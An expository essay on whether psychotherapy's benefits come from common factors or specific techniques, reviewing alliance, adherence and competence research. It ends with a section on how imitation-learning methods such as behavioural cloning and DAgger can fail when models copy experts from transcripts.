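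Therapies seriously intended to work usually do about equally well, with exceptions for some specific problems. Common factors are a reasonable guess at the cause, but equal results can have other causes. DeRubeis and colleagues point out that older antidepressants that act mainly on norepinephrine work about as well on average as newer ones that act on serotonin, yet hardly anyone concludes that both work through the doctor's manner. Psychotherapy and medication also work about equally well for panic disorder and social phobia. Cuijpers and colleagues suggest that two therapies could reach the same result in different ways, because depression affects a person's thoughts, habits and relationships, and each of these affects the others. A therapy that improves any one of them may end up improving them all.

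### The contextual model

The psychologist Bruce Wampold's contextual model is the most developed account of how common factors could produce the benefit. It builds on *Persuasion and Healing* (1961), in which Jerome Frank argued that every therapy offers a working relationship, a credible explanation of the problem, a structured procedure or ritual, and a setting that people associate with healing.

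In Wampold's model, client and therapist must first form a basic bond. *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy* (2025) describes their first meeting as one between strangers, in which the client is deciding whether to trust the therapist. Once the bond has formed, therapy can help in three ways.

One route to benefit that all therapies share is the relationship between therapist and client. Contact with someone who is honest, caring and interested may do people good, especially if they have little of it elsewhere. Another is expectation. The therapist offers an explanation of why the client is suffering and suggests tasks to relieve it, and the client begins to hope that he or she can do the tasks and that they will help. The last route is the tasks themselves, which make the explanation more convincing and get the client to do something healthy, such as seeing friends again or being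 less self-critical.

Wampold contrasts this with a "medical model" of therapy, in which each technique repairs a particular fault. For example, a depressed client might write down gloomy predictions and check them against what happens. In the medical model, this exercise works because it corrects the distorted thinking that causes the depression. In the contextual model, it works because it gives the client hope and something useful to do, and a different exercise with an equally believable explanation should work just as well. The explanation has to make sense to the client but needn't be true. *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions* quotes Wampold and Imel as asking for "a cogent rationale that is accepted by the client". Both breathing trainings for panic met that condition, even though their theories contradicted each other.

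The model also fits the dismantling results, since a therapy with one part removed still has a relationship, an explanation and tasks. But it doesn't imply that therapists can drop technique and simply be kind, because without an explanation and tasks they would lose most of two of the model's three routes to benefit. Laska et al. (2014), who defend the common-factors approach, write that they aren't arguing for discarding tested treatments.

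The best evidence for the model comes from the placebo therapies described earlier. Where they matched the real treatment in structure, including the therapists' training, specific therapies had an advantage of only 0.15. A meta-analysis in Cuijpers and colleagues' collection gives a similar figure for depression. Across 30 comparisons, supportive counselling, in which the therapist listens and encourages but doesn't direct the client, did only 0.20 worse than other therapies. That gap depended heavily on which therapy the researchers favoured.

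Technique may contribute more than these small gaps suggest. Clients who talk to a trained listener for twelve hours may face painful memories or question their own assumptions even when the treatment doesn't call for it, and the therapist may help them do it. The comparison would then be between a planned technique and an improvised version of it.

### Does a good relationship make clients better?

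Researchers have studied the relationship between client and therapist more than any other common factor. They usually measure the therapeutic alliance, which is the bond between the two and their agreement on the therapy's goals and tasks. Clients typically rate statements such as "We agree on what is important for me to work on." *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome (confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299). The correlation was nearly the same (0.275) in 23 studies of internet-based therapy, and only 2% of the studies found a negative correlation.

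Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other:

0.278² ≈ 0.077, or about 8%

If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59% of clients with an above-average alliance have a better-than-average outcome, compared with 41% of the rest. The alliance helps predict outcomes, but many clients do badly despite a good alliance or recover despite a poor one.

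The 8% figure describes differences among people who all had therapy, so it doesn't measure how much of therapy's benefit the alliance produces. If every therapist in a study formed an equally good alliance with every client, there would be no correlation, even if nobody could have recovered without the alliance. Something else could also produce the correlation of 0.278, even if the alliance had no effect.

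DeRubeis and colleagues describe four possible explanations for the link between a good alliance and a client's improvement. Some therapists may be better than others at forming alliances, and their clients may improve because of it. Some clients may get on well with any therapist and would have recovered anyway. Particular clients and therapists may suit each other. Or clients may start to feel better first and then think more highly of the therapist. Only the first explanation gives a clear reason to train therapists in forming alliances.

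There is some evidence that clients' symptoms improve before the alliance does. In two studies of cognitive therapy, the alliance early in treatment didn't predict how much symptoms changed afterwards, but clients who had already improved had better alliances later. Tang and DeRubeis found that when clients' depression lifted suddenly between two sessions, the alliance was no better than usual just before the change but was better in the session after it. Other studies suggest the opposite. Klein and colleagues studied a therapy for depression in which therapists focus closely on their relationship with the client, and found that early alliance predicted later improvement, while early improvement didn't predict later alliance. DeRubeis and colleagues think the alliance may matter more in some therapies than in others.

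Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, pooled individual patients' records and tracked each patient from session to session early in treatment. When a patient's alliance improved, symptoms tended to be lower afterwards, and when symptoms fell, the alliance tended to improve. Comparing patients with themselves addresses much of the concern that the link merely reflects some patients being easy to work with, because a patient who gets on with everyone does so in every session. Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, addressed the same concern using 152 studies and found that the therapist's contribution to the alliance affected how closely the alliance was related to outcome.

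These are good replies to the claim that the alliance is only a by-product of recovery, but they don't rule out an outside event that improves both. A client who makes up with her sister in week three may be more open with her therapist in week four and less depressed in week five. An experiment could settle the matter by randomly assigning therapists either to keep working on the alliance or to leave it as it is. Cuijpers and colleagues think such an experiment would be ethically difficult but not impossible.

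Cuijpers and colleagues set a high standard for saying that a factor causes improvement in therapy. The factor has to change before symptoms do, and more of it should bring more benefit. Researchers also have to rule out other causes, manipulate the factor in experiments and have a plausible theory of how it works. Cuijpers and colleagues conclude that no common factor meets this standard.

No specific ingredient meets it either. Cognitive therapy, for example, is supposed to work by changing dysfunctional thinking. A meta-analysis of 26 studies found that depressed people's thinking improved along with their mood, but on the whole it improved about as much with other psychotherapies or antidepressants. Better thinking may be how people recover from depression whatever the treatment, or it may just be part of feeling better. So the critique weakens the case for common factors, but it doesn't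 strengthen the case for technique.

### Dividing the benefit into percentages

Many therapists learned a simpler answer, which the psychologist Michael Lambert published as a pie chart in 1992. He attributed 40% of clients' improvement to events outside therapy, 30% to common factors, 15% to placebo effects and expectation, and 15% to technique. The chart spread well beyond psychotherapy. *The Relational Fit in Organizational Interventions* (2021), an article about workplaces, presents the 15% for technique as a research finding.

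Solem traced the chart to a 1986 book chapter that contains few numbers, and couldn't work out how Lambert had arrived at the percentages. Cuijpers and colleagues describe the percentages as rough estimates based on impressions of the literature. A later version of the chart replaced "common factors" with "therapeutic alliance" but kept the 30%, although the alliance is only one of many common factors.

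Wampold's 2001 chart has a more detailed justification. It attributes 70% of the effect of therapy to general factors and at most 8% to specific ones, leaving 22% unexplained. Solem objects that some of the figures behind the chart come from narrow sets of studies. For instance, the evidence that technique adds nothing came almost entirely from studies of CBT, and in many of them the added component was muscle relaxation.

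*Development and Validation of the Psychotherapeutic Effectiveness Attribution Questionnaire (PEAQ-12)* lists published estimates of 15%, 13% and 1% for the contribution of technique alone. Two analyses of depression trials tried to improve on such estimates by subtraction. The researchers attributed the improvement in control groups to outside events, the extra improvement with supportive counselling to common factors, and any further improvement with other therapies to technique.

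| Analysis | Outside therapy | Common factors | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| 2024 | 59% | 22% | 20% |

The share attributed to common factors fell by more than half, while the share attributed to technique hardly changed. The first team, which included Cuijpers, had warned that bias in the trials made its estimates unreliable.

Better trials would give steadier estimates, but the subtraction also assumes that each factor adds a separate amount. Suppose exposure reduces a client's anxiety by ten points if she trusts the therapist enough to go through with it, but neither exposure nor trust helps without the other. Removing either one loses all ten points, so subtraction would credit each with 100% of the benefit. Solem compares the argument to asking whether formation or fitness decides a football match.

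Solem also describes a student therapist at a university training clinic who was treating a patient with panic disorder. Without warning, the student stood up and began to spin the patient round in a chair. The student had evidently read about interoceptive exposure (deliberately bringing on feared sensations) but had not explained it or obtained the patient's agreement. The technique was correct but incomplete. Neither the patient nor the supervisor had any way of knowing that the dizziness was meant to test a fear.

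### Common factors can be hard to copy

Therapy could still require expertise even though therapies share what makes them work. A "common" factor is one found in most therapies, and it could be difficult to provide or invisible in a transcript. Some people have nevertheless concluded from the Dodo bird verdict that therapy needs little expertise. Solem describes a recent Norwegian debate about whether therapists have to be psychologists, in which a counsellor at a drop-in service argued that being a supportive listener may be enough. That could well be right for mild depression, given how well supportive counselling does in trials.

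In 2004, Lambert and Ogles drew up a list of common factors, which Cuijpers and colleagues reprint. It includes warmth and reassurance, as well as feedback, insight, practice, testing beliefs against reality and encouragement to face fears. Several of these would count as techniques in a CBT manual. By contrast, a written agenda is fairly distinctive of CBT, and anyone can copy it.

The alliance is even harder to identify. Flückiger and colleagues observe that a researcher can point to an empathic remark in a transcript but can't mark any single response as "the alliance", because it develops over the whole exchange. They illustrate this with a session of CBT for anxiety. The client has been asked to keep a diary of his thoughts and calls it "damned silly stuff". The therapist keeps asking questions rather than reassuring him or explaining again why diaries help, and learns that the client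 misses his wilder life before marriage and fears what an honest look at it might lead to. The therapist then asks whether the client's wife is reading the diary. The client had thought of discussing it with her but is no longer sure he should.

Early in that session the therapist says, "I really appreciate your openness and trust." That sentence is surface form, which a language model or a bored therapist can easily produce. The client's trust is a belief about the therapist, justified only if the therapist will keep his secrets, notice when the plan isn't working and take his fears about his marriage seriously. *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence* (2026), a plan for a study of how interpersonal skills develop in different professions, treats such skills as something people have to acquire.

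Wampold's model requires the client to believe that the therapist understands and can help, but a client can believe this when neither is true. Warm wording might then produce real hope and some real improvement, at least for a while. Whether the trust is justified matters most when the client acts on it. Someone who trusts a therapist may write down thoughts that could end a marriage, or stop avoiding what frightens them most. If the therapist has judged the situation badly, greater trust makes the client more likely to follow the bad advice.

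## Do therapists who follow the method more closely get better results?

Psychotherapy researchers rate both adherence and competence. Adherence is how far a therapist does what the manual prescribes. Competence is how skilfully the therapist does it, including whether it suits the client at that moment. The student therapist who spun a patient round in a chair was using interoceptive exposure, a technique from treatment manuals for panic disorder. A rater with a checklist of those techniques could tick it off, since the patient presumably got dizzy, but a rater judging competence would give the student a very low mark.

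An adherence score therefore roughly measures how closely a therapist copies a treatment's surface form. If the form itself produces the benefit, clients of the most adherent therapists should recover best. But if the form helps only when used at the right moment, competence should predict recovery better than adherence does.

### How raters score a session

*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) describes the recommended rating procedure. Two or more trained raters watch or listen to a random sample of recorded sessions from the different phases of a therapy and score each session on a validated scale with a detailed scoring manual. Many studies don't meet this standard. The studies that Power and colleagues collected rated about a third of the sessions on average.

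*Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (Bergvall, Linde and colleagues, 2024) used both kinds of scale in a study of CBT in Stockholm. Raters scored adherence on 26 items, such as setting an agenda, following up homework and challenging beliefs, each from 0 (not at all) to 4 (to a very high degree). They scored competence on the 12 items of the Cognitive Therapy Scale-Revised, each from 0 (incompetent) to 6 (expert), with a pass mark of 36 out of 72.

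The two ratings aren't fully separate. A rater can't judge how skilfully a therapist challenged a belief if the therapist never challenged one, so competence requires some adherence. Boswell, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training*, add that competence scales often cover general behaviour such as building rapport. A high competence score may therefore partly reflect the common factors.

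### Do the scores predict recovery?

Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010) reviewed 36 studies in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*. The average correlation with patients' outcomes was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither was statistically significant. They wrote that one possible explanation is that adherence and competence play little role in whether symptoms change. But they urged caution about the averages because the results varied widely between studies.

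Twelve years later, Power and colleagues analysed 62 studies. They also looked at treatment integrity, which is supposed to combine adherence and competence with avoiding techniques from other therapies. They analysed studies separately depending on whether the researchers had accounted for which therapist treated which patient. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Rating | Ignoring who treated whom | Allowing for who treated whom |
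|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.16) | 0.04 (−0.18 to 0.25) |
| Competence | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.26) | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.21) |
| Integrity | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.23) | 0.23 (0.01 to 0.43) |

A correlation of 0.17 is small. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 55% of patients treated with above-average competence have an above-average outcome, compared with 45% of the rest. Still, the correlation is more than twice what Webb and colleagues found. Power and colleagues suggest that the older studies measured the wrong things. Some counted how often therapists took a particular action, and others used lists of techniques that therapists were free to use or ignore. Newer studies have more reliable scales and often test treatments designed for one disorder. When Power and colleagues added back nine results they had left out from the earlier review, their correlations hardly changed, so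 leaving out old studies doesn't explain the difference.

The right-hand column makes the competence result less convincing. Suppose one therapist is unusually warm and quick to notice trouble. Her patients do well, and raters give her high marks for competence, perhaps because of the same qualities. If she treats ten patients, an analysis that ignores who treated whom counts her as ten pieces of evidence that skill with the technique matters. In the seven studies that allowed for this, the correlation with competence fell to 0.03. But those studies had only 517 patients in total, and their interval still includes 0.17, so the association may not have disappeared.

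Integrity is the only rating with a significant correlation in both columns, but the 0.23 comes from three studies. Researchers have also used the word for different things, and some reported on "integrity" without checking whether therapists avoided techniques from other therapies.

Competence may also matter more for some problems than for others. Power and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between competence and outcome in studies of anxiety disorders, but a negative correlation in studies of addiction. In *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues (2012) had five raters score two videotaped sessions per patient for both competence and adherence. Competence strongly predicted how much patients improved (with regression coefficients of 0.79 and 0.59 on two measures), and adding adherence didn't improve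 the prediction. The competence scale was specific to the treatment, which may be why it predicted improvement so well.

Adherence is more closely linked to better results in work with children and parents. Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence*, found a significant correlation of 0.096, but this explains less than 1% of the variation in outcomes, as *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* notes. *The Association Between Facilitator Competent Adherence and Outcomes in Parenting Programs* covers 18 studies of courses for parents. In 14 of them, families did better on at least one measure when the person running the course followed it closely and well, and no study found that they did worse. However, eight of the 14 had mixed results,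 and a study that tests several outcomes is more likely to find a link with one of them by chance. Even so, the material may account for more of the benefit in parenting courses than in other practices.

Most of the adult evidence comes from clinical trials or trainees, so Bergvall and colleagues' study of ordinary care is useful. At two public psychiatric clinics, 23 therapists treated 85 patients with depression, anxiety disorders, obsessive-compulsive disorder or post-traumatic stress. Experts rated adherence from a recording of the fifth session, and at the end of treatment patients and therapists rated it for the whole treatment. To measure competence, the researchers had each therapist conduct a 45-minute session with a psychology student who played a patient with panic disorder and depression, so that every therapist faced much the same patient.

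The real patients improved by 0.80 to 1.36 standard deviations, but there was no control group, so it's unclear how much of that was due to the therapy. Therapists' competence didn't predict which patients improved. Two of the links between adherence and improvement were statistically significant, but they amounted to 0.03 standard deviations. Patients rated adherence higher than therapists did, at an average of 3.37 out of 4 compared with 2.70, and a therapist's rating didn't predict the patient's.

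Bergvall and colleagues say their study was too small to settle the question. Each of the 23 therapists had only one competence score, and with so few scores, a correlation with therapists' average results has to exceed about 0.41 to be statistically significant. Competence in role-plays with an actor may also have been a poor guide to competence with real patients, since two small earlier studies found only a weak association between the two.

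### Why adherence could matter and not show up

These correlations don't show that the methods are ineffective. They compare therapists who all used the method to some degree, so they can't show what would have happened to patients whose therapists didn't use it.

Therapists in trials also resemble each other more than therapists in general do, because researchers select, train and supervise them to keep them close to the manual. Narrowing the range of a rating shrinks its correlation with anything else:

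correlation in the trial = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Here *r* is the correlation among all therapists and *u* is the spread of scores in the trial divided by the spread among all therapists. If the true correlation is 0.30 and training halves the spread, the correlation in the trial will be about 0.16. Detecting a correlation of 0.30 with 80% power takes about 85 patients, but detecting 0.16 takes over 300. The samples in Power and colleagues' review averaged 90 patients. Power and colleagues therefore think the correlations could be larger in routine care. Bergvall and colleagues' results don't support that, but their clinics had spent years promoting standardised treatment, so scores there may not have varied much either.

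Therapists also change how closely they follow the manual depending on how the client is doing. A therapist whose client isn't improving may follow it more strictly, which links high adherence to poor results even if adherence helps. Another may put the manual aside for a client in crisis, which links low adherence to poor results even if putting it aside was right. If both happen often enough, the correlation could be close to zero whatever effect adherence has. Comparing patients on high and low doses of a painkiller would have a similar problem, because doctors give the high doses to people in the most pain.

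The relationship may also not be a straight line. If patients do best with moderate adherence and equally badly at both extremes, the correlation is zero even though adherence matters a great deal. Barber and colleagues found this pattern in counselling for cocaine addiction in 2006, and another study found it in therapy for depression, but Bergvall and colleagues looked for it in their data and found no sign of it. Competence may matter only at the extremes. According to *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation*, Branson and colleagues found no steady relationship between competence and outcome in CBT, but patients of the most competent tenth of therapists did better and patients of the least competent tenth did worst. Most therapists fall between these extremes and may be competent enough that differences in their skill have little effect on outcomes.

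All of these explanations are plausible, and each makes the lack of a correlation weaker evidence against the methods, but none is evidence that closer adherence helps. Boswell and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of direct comparisons that found no significant difference in outcomes between therapy that followed a manual and therapy that didn't.

### Pressing on with the technique

A moderate level of adherence would make sense if therapists should sometimes stop following the manual. One such time was when the client called his thought diary "damned silly stuff." Explaining again why diaries help would have followed the manual perfectly, but it probably wouldn't have addressed what was bothering him.

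In a 1996 study of cognitive therapy for depression, Castonguay and colleagues found that pressing on with technique while the relationship was under strain was associated with worse results. Boswell and colleagues cite the study as evidence that rigid adherence can do harm. But the finding is a correlation, and a client who has lost faith in the therapist may do badly whatever the therapist does next. Power and colleagues mention a 2008 study of psychodynamic therapy for cocaine dependence, by Barber and colleagues, in which adherence seemed to help more when the alliance between therapist and client was weak. The two studies looked at different therapies and conditions, so their findings don't necessarily conflict, but they don't establish when a therapist should depart from the manual.

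Training therapists to follow a manual can have side effects. *Effects of Training in Time-Limited Dynamic Psychotherapy* (1993) reports on 16 therapists who spent a year learning a short form of psychodynamic therapy. After the training, their sessions resembled the manual more closely, but they also had more negative exchanges with patients, which the training was meant to reduce.

There is also some experimental evidence that well-timed departures from the method help. In 2016, Westra, Constantino and Antony ran a randomised trial for people with generalised anxiety disorder, which causes persistent and excessive worry. According to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, therapists in one group gave standard CBT, while those in the other learned to switch to motivational interviewing whenever a patient resisted. In motivational interviewing, the therapist stops arguing for change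 and explores the patient's own reasons for and against it. The two groups did equally well at the end of treatment, but patients in the second group worried less over the following 12 months. Their therapists had both an extra technique and a rule about when to use it, so the trial can't separate the benefit of good timing from that of motivational interviewing.

### Therapists without the method

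A more drastic test of whether the method matters is to give clients a helper who has never learned it. Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley did this at Vanderbilt University in a study published in 1979. Their clients were college students with problems such as depression, anxiety and shyness. Highly experienced psychotherapists treated about half of them, and the others saw college professors who had no training in therapy but were known for being warm and easy to talk to. Strupp and Hadley reasoned that the therapists would offer both technique and a good relationship, while the professors would offer only the relationship, so any advantage for the therapists' clients would be due to technique.

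On average, the two groups of clients improved by about the same amount. But each group had only about 15 clients, so by the formula given earlier, the study could reliably detect only a difference of at least about a full standard deviation. The result therefore doesn't show that training in psychotherapy is pointless, though many people took it that way.

The averages also hid large differences between clients. Strupp and colleagues reexamined individual cases and found that the professional therapists did well with clients who were motivated and formed a good relationship early on. Neither the therapists nor the professors had much success with hostile, mistrustful clients. The therapists mostly hadn't adapted their approach to these clients, so the study didn't test whether adapting it would have helped the people who might have needed skilled technique most.

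Strupp later criticised the design too, saying that the therapists and professors should have been matched for warmth and friendliness beforehand (quoted in Anderson, Crowley and colleagues, 2015, *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status*). He and Hadley had picked the professors for warmth and the therapists for experience. If the professors were warmer, that could have offset a real benefit of technique. Anderson and colleagues add that the professors' clients also got most of the other common factors, since they too met regularly with someone whose job was to help.

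Larger reviews of lay counsellors reached similar results, though researchers disputed the quality of the evidence. Stein and Lambert (1984) report that Durlak reviewed over 40 studies in 1979 and concluded that helpers without graduate training did at least as well as professionals. Fisher and Nietzel then rejected nearly all of those studies as too flawed to use. *Does Professional Training Make a Therapist More Effective?* (1985) left out the problematic studies and found the two groups about equally effective. Professionals may have had a slight advantage in brief treatments and with older patients.

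Experience doesn't seem to make much difference either. Smith and Glass compared several hundred studies in 1977 and found a correlation of 0.00 between therapists' years of experience and their results. But only about 30% of the therapists had five or more years of training and experience, and Stein and Lambert note that the experienced therapists may not have seen clients comparable to those of the less experienced ones.

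These reviews are better evidence about qualifications than about methods. A lay counsellor may have taken a short course in the same technique the professional uses. If the two do equally well, that could mean the technique doesn't matter, or that people can learn it without a doctorate.

### What better therapists do differently

Some therapists get better results than others. Differences between therapists account for 5% to 9% of the variation in clients' outcomes by most estimates, though two teams that reanalysed the same depression trial in 2006 disagreed about whether there was any effect.

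In *Therapist Effects*, Anderson, Ogles and colleagues (2009) studied 25 therapists at a university counselling centre to find out what the better ones have in common. The therapists had seen 1,141 clients, who filled in a questionnaire about their distress at every session. The clients' scores fell by about one point per session on average, and a drop of 14 points counts as reliable improvement. One therapist's clients barely improved, and the researchers left that therapist out of the later analyses. Among the other 24, the estimated rate of improvement ranged from 0.67 to 1.29 points per session. At those rates, a client would need about 11 to 21 sessions to improve reliably, depending on the therapist.

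The therapists also took a test of what Anderson and colleagues call facilitative interpersonal skills. They watched eight short videos in which actors re-enacted difficult moments from real therapy sessions. One client was angry and told the therapist "You can't help me." Another hardly spoke, a third deferred to the therapist about everything, and the fourth was controlling and quick to blame. At set points, the therapists responded aloud as if the client were in the room, and the researchers recorded their unrehearsed answers. Two psychologists who didn't know how well the therapists' clients had done scored the answers for qualities such as warmth, empathy, persuasiveness and hopefulness.

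Therapists who scored higher on the videos had clients who improved faster (*r* = 0.47). The therapists' sex, school of therapy and opinion of their own social skills made no detectable difference. Older therapists got better results, but they also tended to score higher, and age no longer predicted results once the researchers controlled for those scores.

The correlation of 0.47 isn't comparable to the 0.17 for competence because it describes differences between therapists. Squaring it shows that the skill measured by the videos accounts for about 22% of those differences. If therapists account for 5% to 9% of the variation in clients' outcomes, that skill accounts for roughly 1% to 2% of the variation. With only 24 therapists, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.73. The therapists had also held most of the sessions before they took the test, so their success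 with clients may have made them more confident in front of the camera.

Anderson and colleagues dealt with that problem in a 2015 trial by choosing the therapists in advance. They copied Strupp and Hadley's design but varied interpersonal skill as well as training. The 23 therapists were doctoral students, 11 in clinical psychology and the rest in subjects such as biology, chemistry and history. About half of each group had high interpersonal skills, and the rest had low ones. The researchers randomly assigned distressed undergraduates to seven sessions with a therapist or to no treatment.

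Clients of the highly skilled therapists improved more than clients of the less skilled ones, and skill accounted for about 14% of the variation in improvement across the main measures. Having clinical training made no detectable difference. Clients of the less skilled therapists did better than untreated students on only two of seven measures. They were also more likely to drop out early (six did, compared with one client of a highly skilled therapist).

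The trial makes it more likely that something about these therapists caused the better results, but it doesn't show that the video test measured that quality. The researchers sorted therapists mainly by a questionnaire about their own social skills, the same one that had failed to predict results at the counselling centre. They used the videos as a second requirement, which moved only two therapists to the low group. The main analysis also treated the 45 clients as independent, although each therapist saw about two of them, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The "trained" therapists were students treating people who hadn't asked for therapy, so the result is little evidence about experienced clinicians.

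The video test nevertheless comes closer than most checklists to measuring what competence is supposed to mean, because it tests how a therapist responds when a client won't cooperate. But it covers only the therapist's first reply, since an actor on a recording can't answer back. A good first reply may be a fair sign of how therapists handle the rest of a session if they learned by talking to people, but it would be a much poorer sign if they had practised only first replies.

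## What can a learner miss when it copies only what an expert does?

A trainee who studies only recordings of expert therapy sessions never finds out how a client would have reacted to a different reply. Neither does a computer system that learns from session transcripts. Machine-learning researchers have worked out in some detail what such a learner can miss, mostly in driving and games rather than therapy.

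### Predicting the expert's next move

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It starts from recordings that pair each situation with the action the expert took. In therapy, the situation might be the conversation so far, and the action would be the therapist's next reply. The computer then looks for a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It chooses the policy that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable, meaning the one with the largest value of:

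sum, over all recorded moments, of log(probability the policy gives to the expert's action)

Foster, Block and Misra note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that training language models to predict text is based on the same objective.

This formula doesn't include the client's recovery. The recordings don't include a score for how the session turned out, and the method doesn't assume that the expert acted well. If a therapist has a useless habit, a policy that reproduces the habit fits the recordings better than one that omits it.

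A learner can easily copy even a perfect expert badly. Suppose half of all clients need a therapist to challenge their beliefs and the other half need support. Challenging and supporting are two moves a therapist can make in a turn of conversation. A move scores 1 if it suits the client and 0 if it doesn't.

| Therapist | Challenges | Supports | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, who reads every client correctly | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
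| Copier that reads 80% of each kind correctly | 50% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Copier that picks a move at random | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |

All three use the two moves equally often, so counting moves can't tell them apart. The random copier's counts match the expert's exactly, but it does no better than a therapist who challenges everybody. Matching an expert's frequencies therefore doesn't show that a copier has the expert's skill. The same limit applies when researchers count the moves of language models and human therapists.

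Behavioural cloning distinguishes between policies better than a count of moves does, as long as the recordings show each client's type. A policy that gives the suitable move a probability of 0.8 would produce ten recorded expert moves with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, compared with about 0.1% for the random policy. Training would therefore favour the policy that better matches its moves to clients.

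### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Recordings of experts mostly contain the situations that experts get into. A skilled therapist rarely insults a client, so the recordings have few examples of how to repair the damage. A learner that copies the therapist and makes one bad remark is then in a situation it has seen few examples of, where it is more likely to make another.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how costly this can be. Let ε be the clone's error rate in situations the expert gets into, and let *T* be the number of steps in the task. If each step can cost at most 1, the clone's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as:

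ε*T*²

To see where the square comes from, suppose a clone has a 1% chance of going wrong on each turn, and one error ruins the rest of the session. On average, about 11 turns will go badly in a 50-turn session and about 37 in a 100-turn session, so doubling the length more than triples the number of bad turns. If the clone recovered immediately from each error, the averages would be only 0.5 and 1.

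Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. After a round of ordinary cloning, the learner acts on its own. The expert then labels each situation the learner reached with the right action. The researchers add these labels to the earlier data, train the learner again and repeat the process. A clinical supervisor does something similar when she reviews a trainee's own sessions and explains what should have come next.

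With this kind of training, the worst-case extra cost is roughly:

*u*ε*T*

Here ε is the error rate in situations the learner gets into, and *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct any mistake within a few steps, *u* is small and the bound is close to ε*T*. But if some mistakes can't be repaired, as when a client walks out for good, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage over plain cloning disappears.

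The problem also affects language models. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to fix software bugs by imitating a larger one. The students solved 22.9% and 23.4% of the test tasks after plain cloning, and 27.3% and 29.8% after a version of DAgger in which student and teacher took turns at random. The researchers also measured how far the smaller student's choices differed from the teacher's in situations the student had reached by itself. This gap stayed small under DAgger, but under plain cloning it narrowed at first and then widened as training continued.

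Plain cloning also taught the smaller student to finish tasks without teaching it to solve them reliably. After training, the student submitted a solution to 97.6% of the tasks, up from 52.1%, but most of the solutions were wrong.

DAgger doesn't help when a clone fails for other reasons. In 2026, *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* tried it on two animal-tracking tasks in which clones had never succeeded, and accuracy stayed at 0%. The study concludes that the tasks were too hard for the model, although it collected only 50 corrected examples for each.

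Errors don't always compound so badly. Foster and colleagues proved that, for a given number of recordings, the gap between a clone's performance and the expert's need only grow in proportion to the length of the task, even if nobody corrects the clone. They analyzed the chance that clone and expert differ at any point in a whole recording, rather than adding up errors step by step. The proof requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the learner uses largely the same parameters at every step, as language models do.

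Under those conditions, asking the expert for corrections brings no general advantage. Therapists probably don't meet those conditions, since the same therapist may answer the same remark differently on different days. When an expert varies like this, the number of recordings a clone needs can again grow with the square of the task's length. No learner can represent the expert's policy exactly if the expert relies on something the learner can't see.

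### Copying the wrong cue

A clone can also predict an expert's actions for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that sees the light can predict braking almost perfectly without looking at the road. But when the clone drives, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so it may not brake for a pedestrian. The clone has mistaken something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause, which the paper calls causal misidentification.

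They produced the effect in several simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, they trained two clones on the same demonstrations. One received the ordinary screen, and the other received the same screen with a symbol added to show the player's previous action. The clone with the symbol was better at predicting the expert's moves in recordings it hadn't trained on, but it scored lower when it played the game.

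De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier team's experiment with driving in a realistic video game. A clone given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than a clone without it, with an error of 0.83 against 0.99. But when the clones drove, the one given the path covered about half as much distance as the other and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the number of collisions varied a lot. Someone who tested the clones only on more recordings of the expert would have chosen the worse driver.

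A model trained to imitate therapists from transcripts could learn the wrong cue for an action. Suppose a therapist who has decided to challenge a client usually asks first, "Can I offer another way of looking at this?" The question predicts the challenge very well, but only because the therapist has already decided to make it. The model could learn to challenge whenever it has just asked the question, without learning what about the client made a challenge appropriate.

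The expert's previous action is a particularly common false cue. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls reliance on this cue the copycat problem. A therapist who supports a client in one turn will often do so in the next, because the client still needs it. A clone can therefore predict the therapist's actions well by repeating the previous one. But if the clone starts with support, it will keep supporting a client who needed a challenge from the start.

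More recordings of the same kind may not help, because the false cue predicts the expert's actions in those too. De Haan and colleagues instead changed the cues and watched what happened, much as Young did with the rats in the corridor. They either asked the expert what to do in selected situations, or let policies that relied on different cues act and compared their scores. Neither method is possible with transcripts alone, since there is no expert to question and the policies' actions can't be scored.

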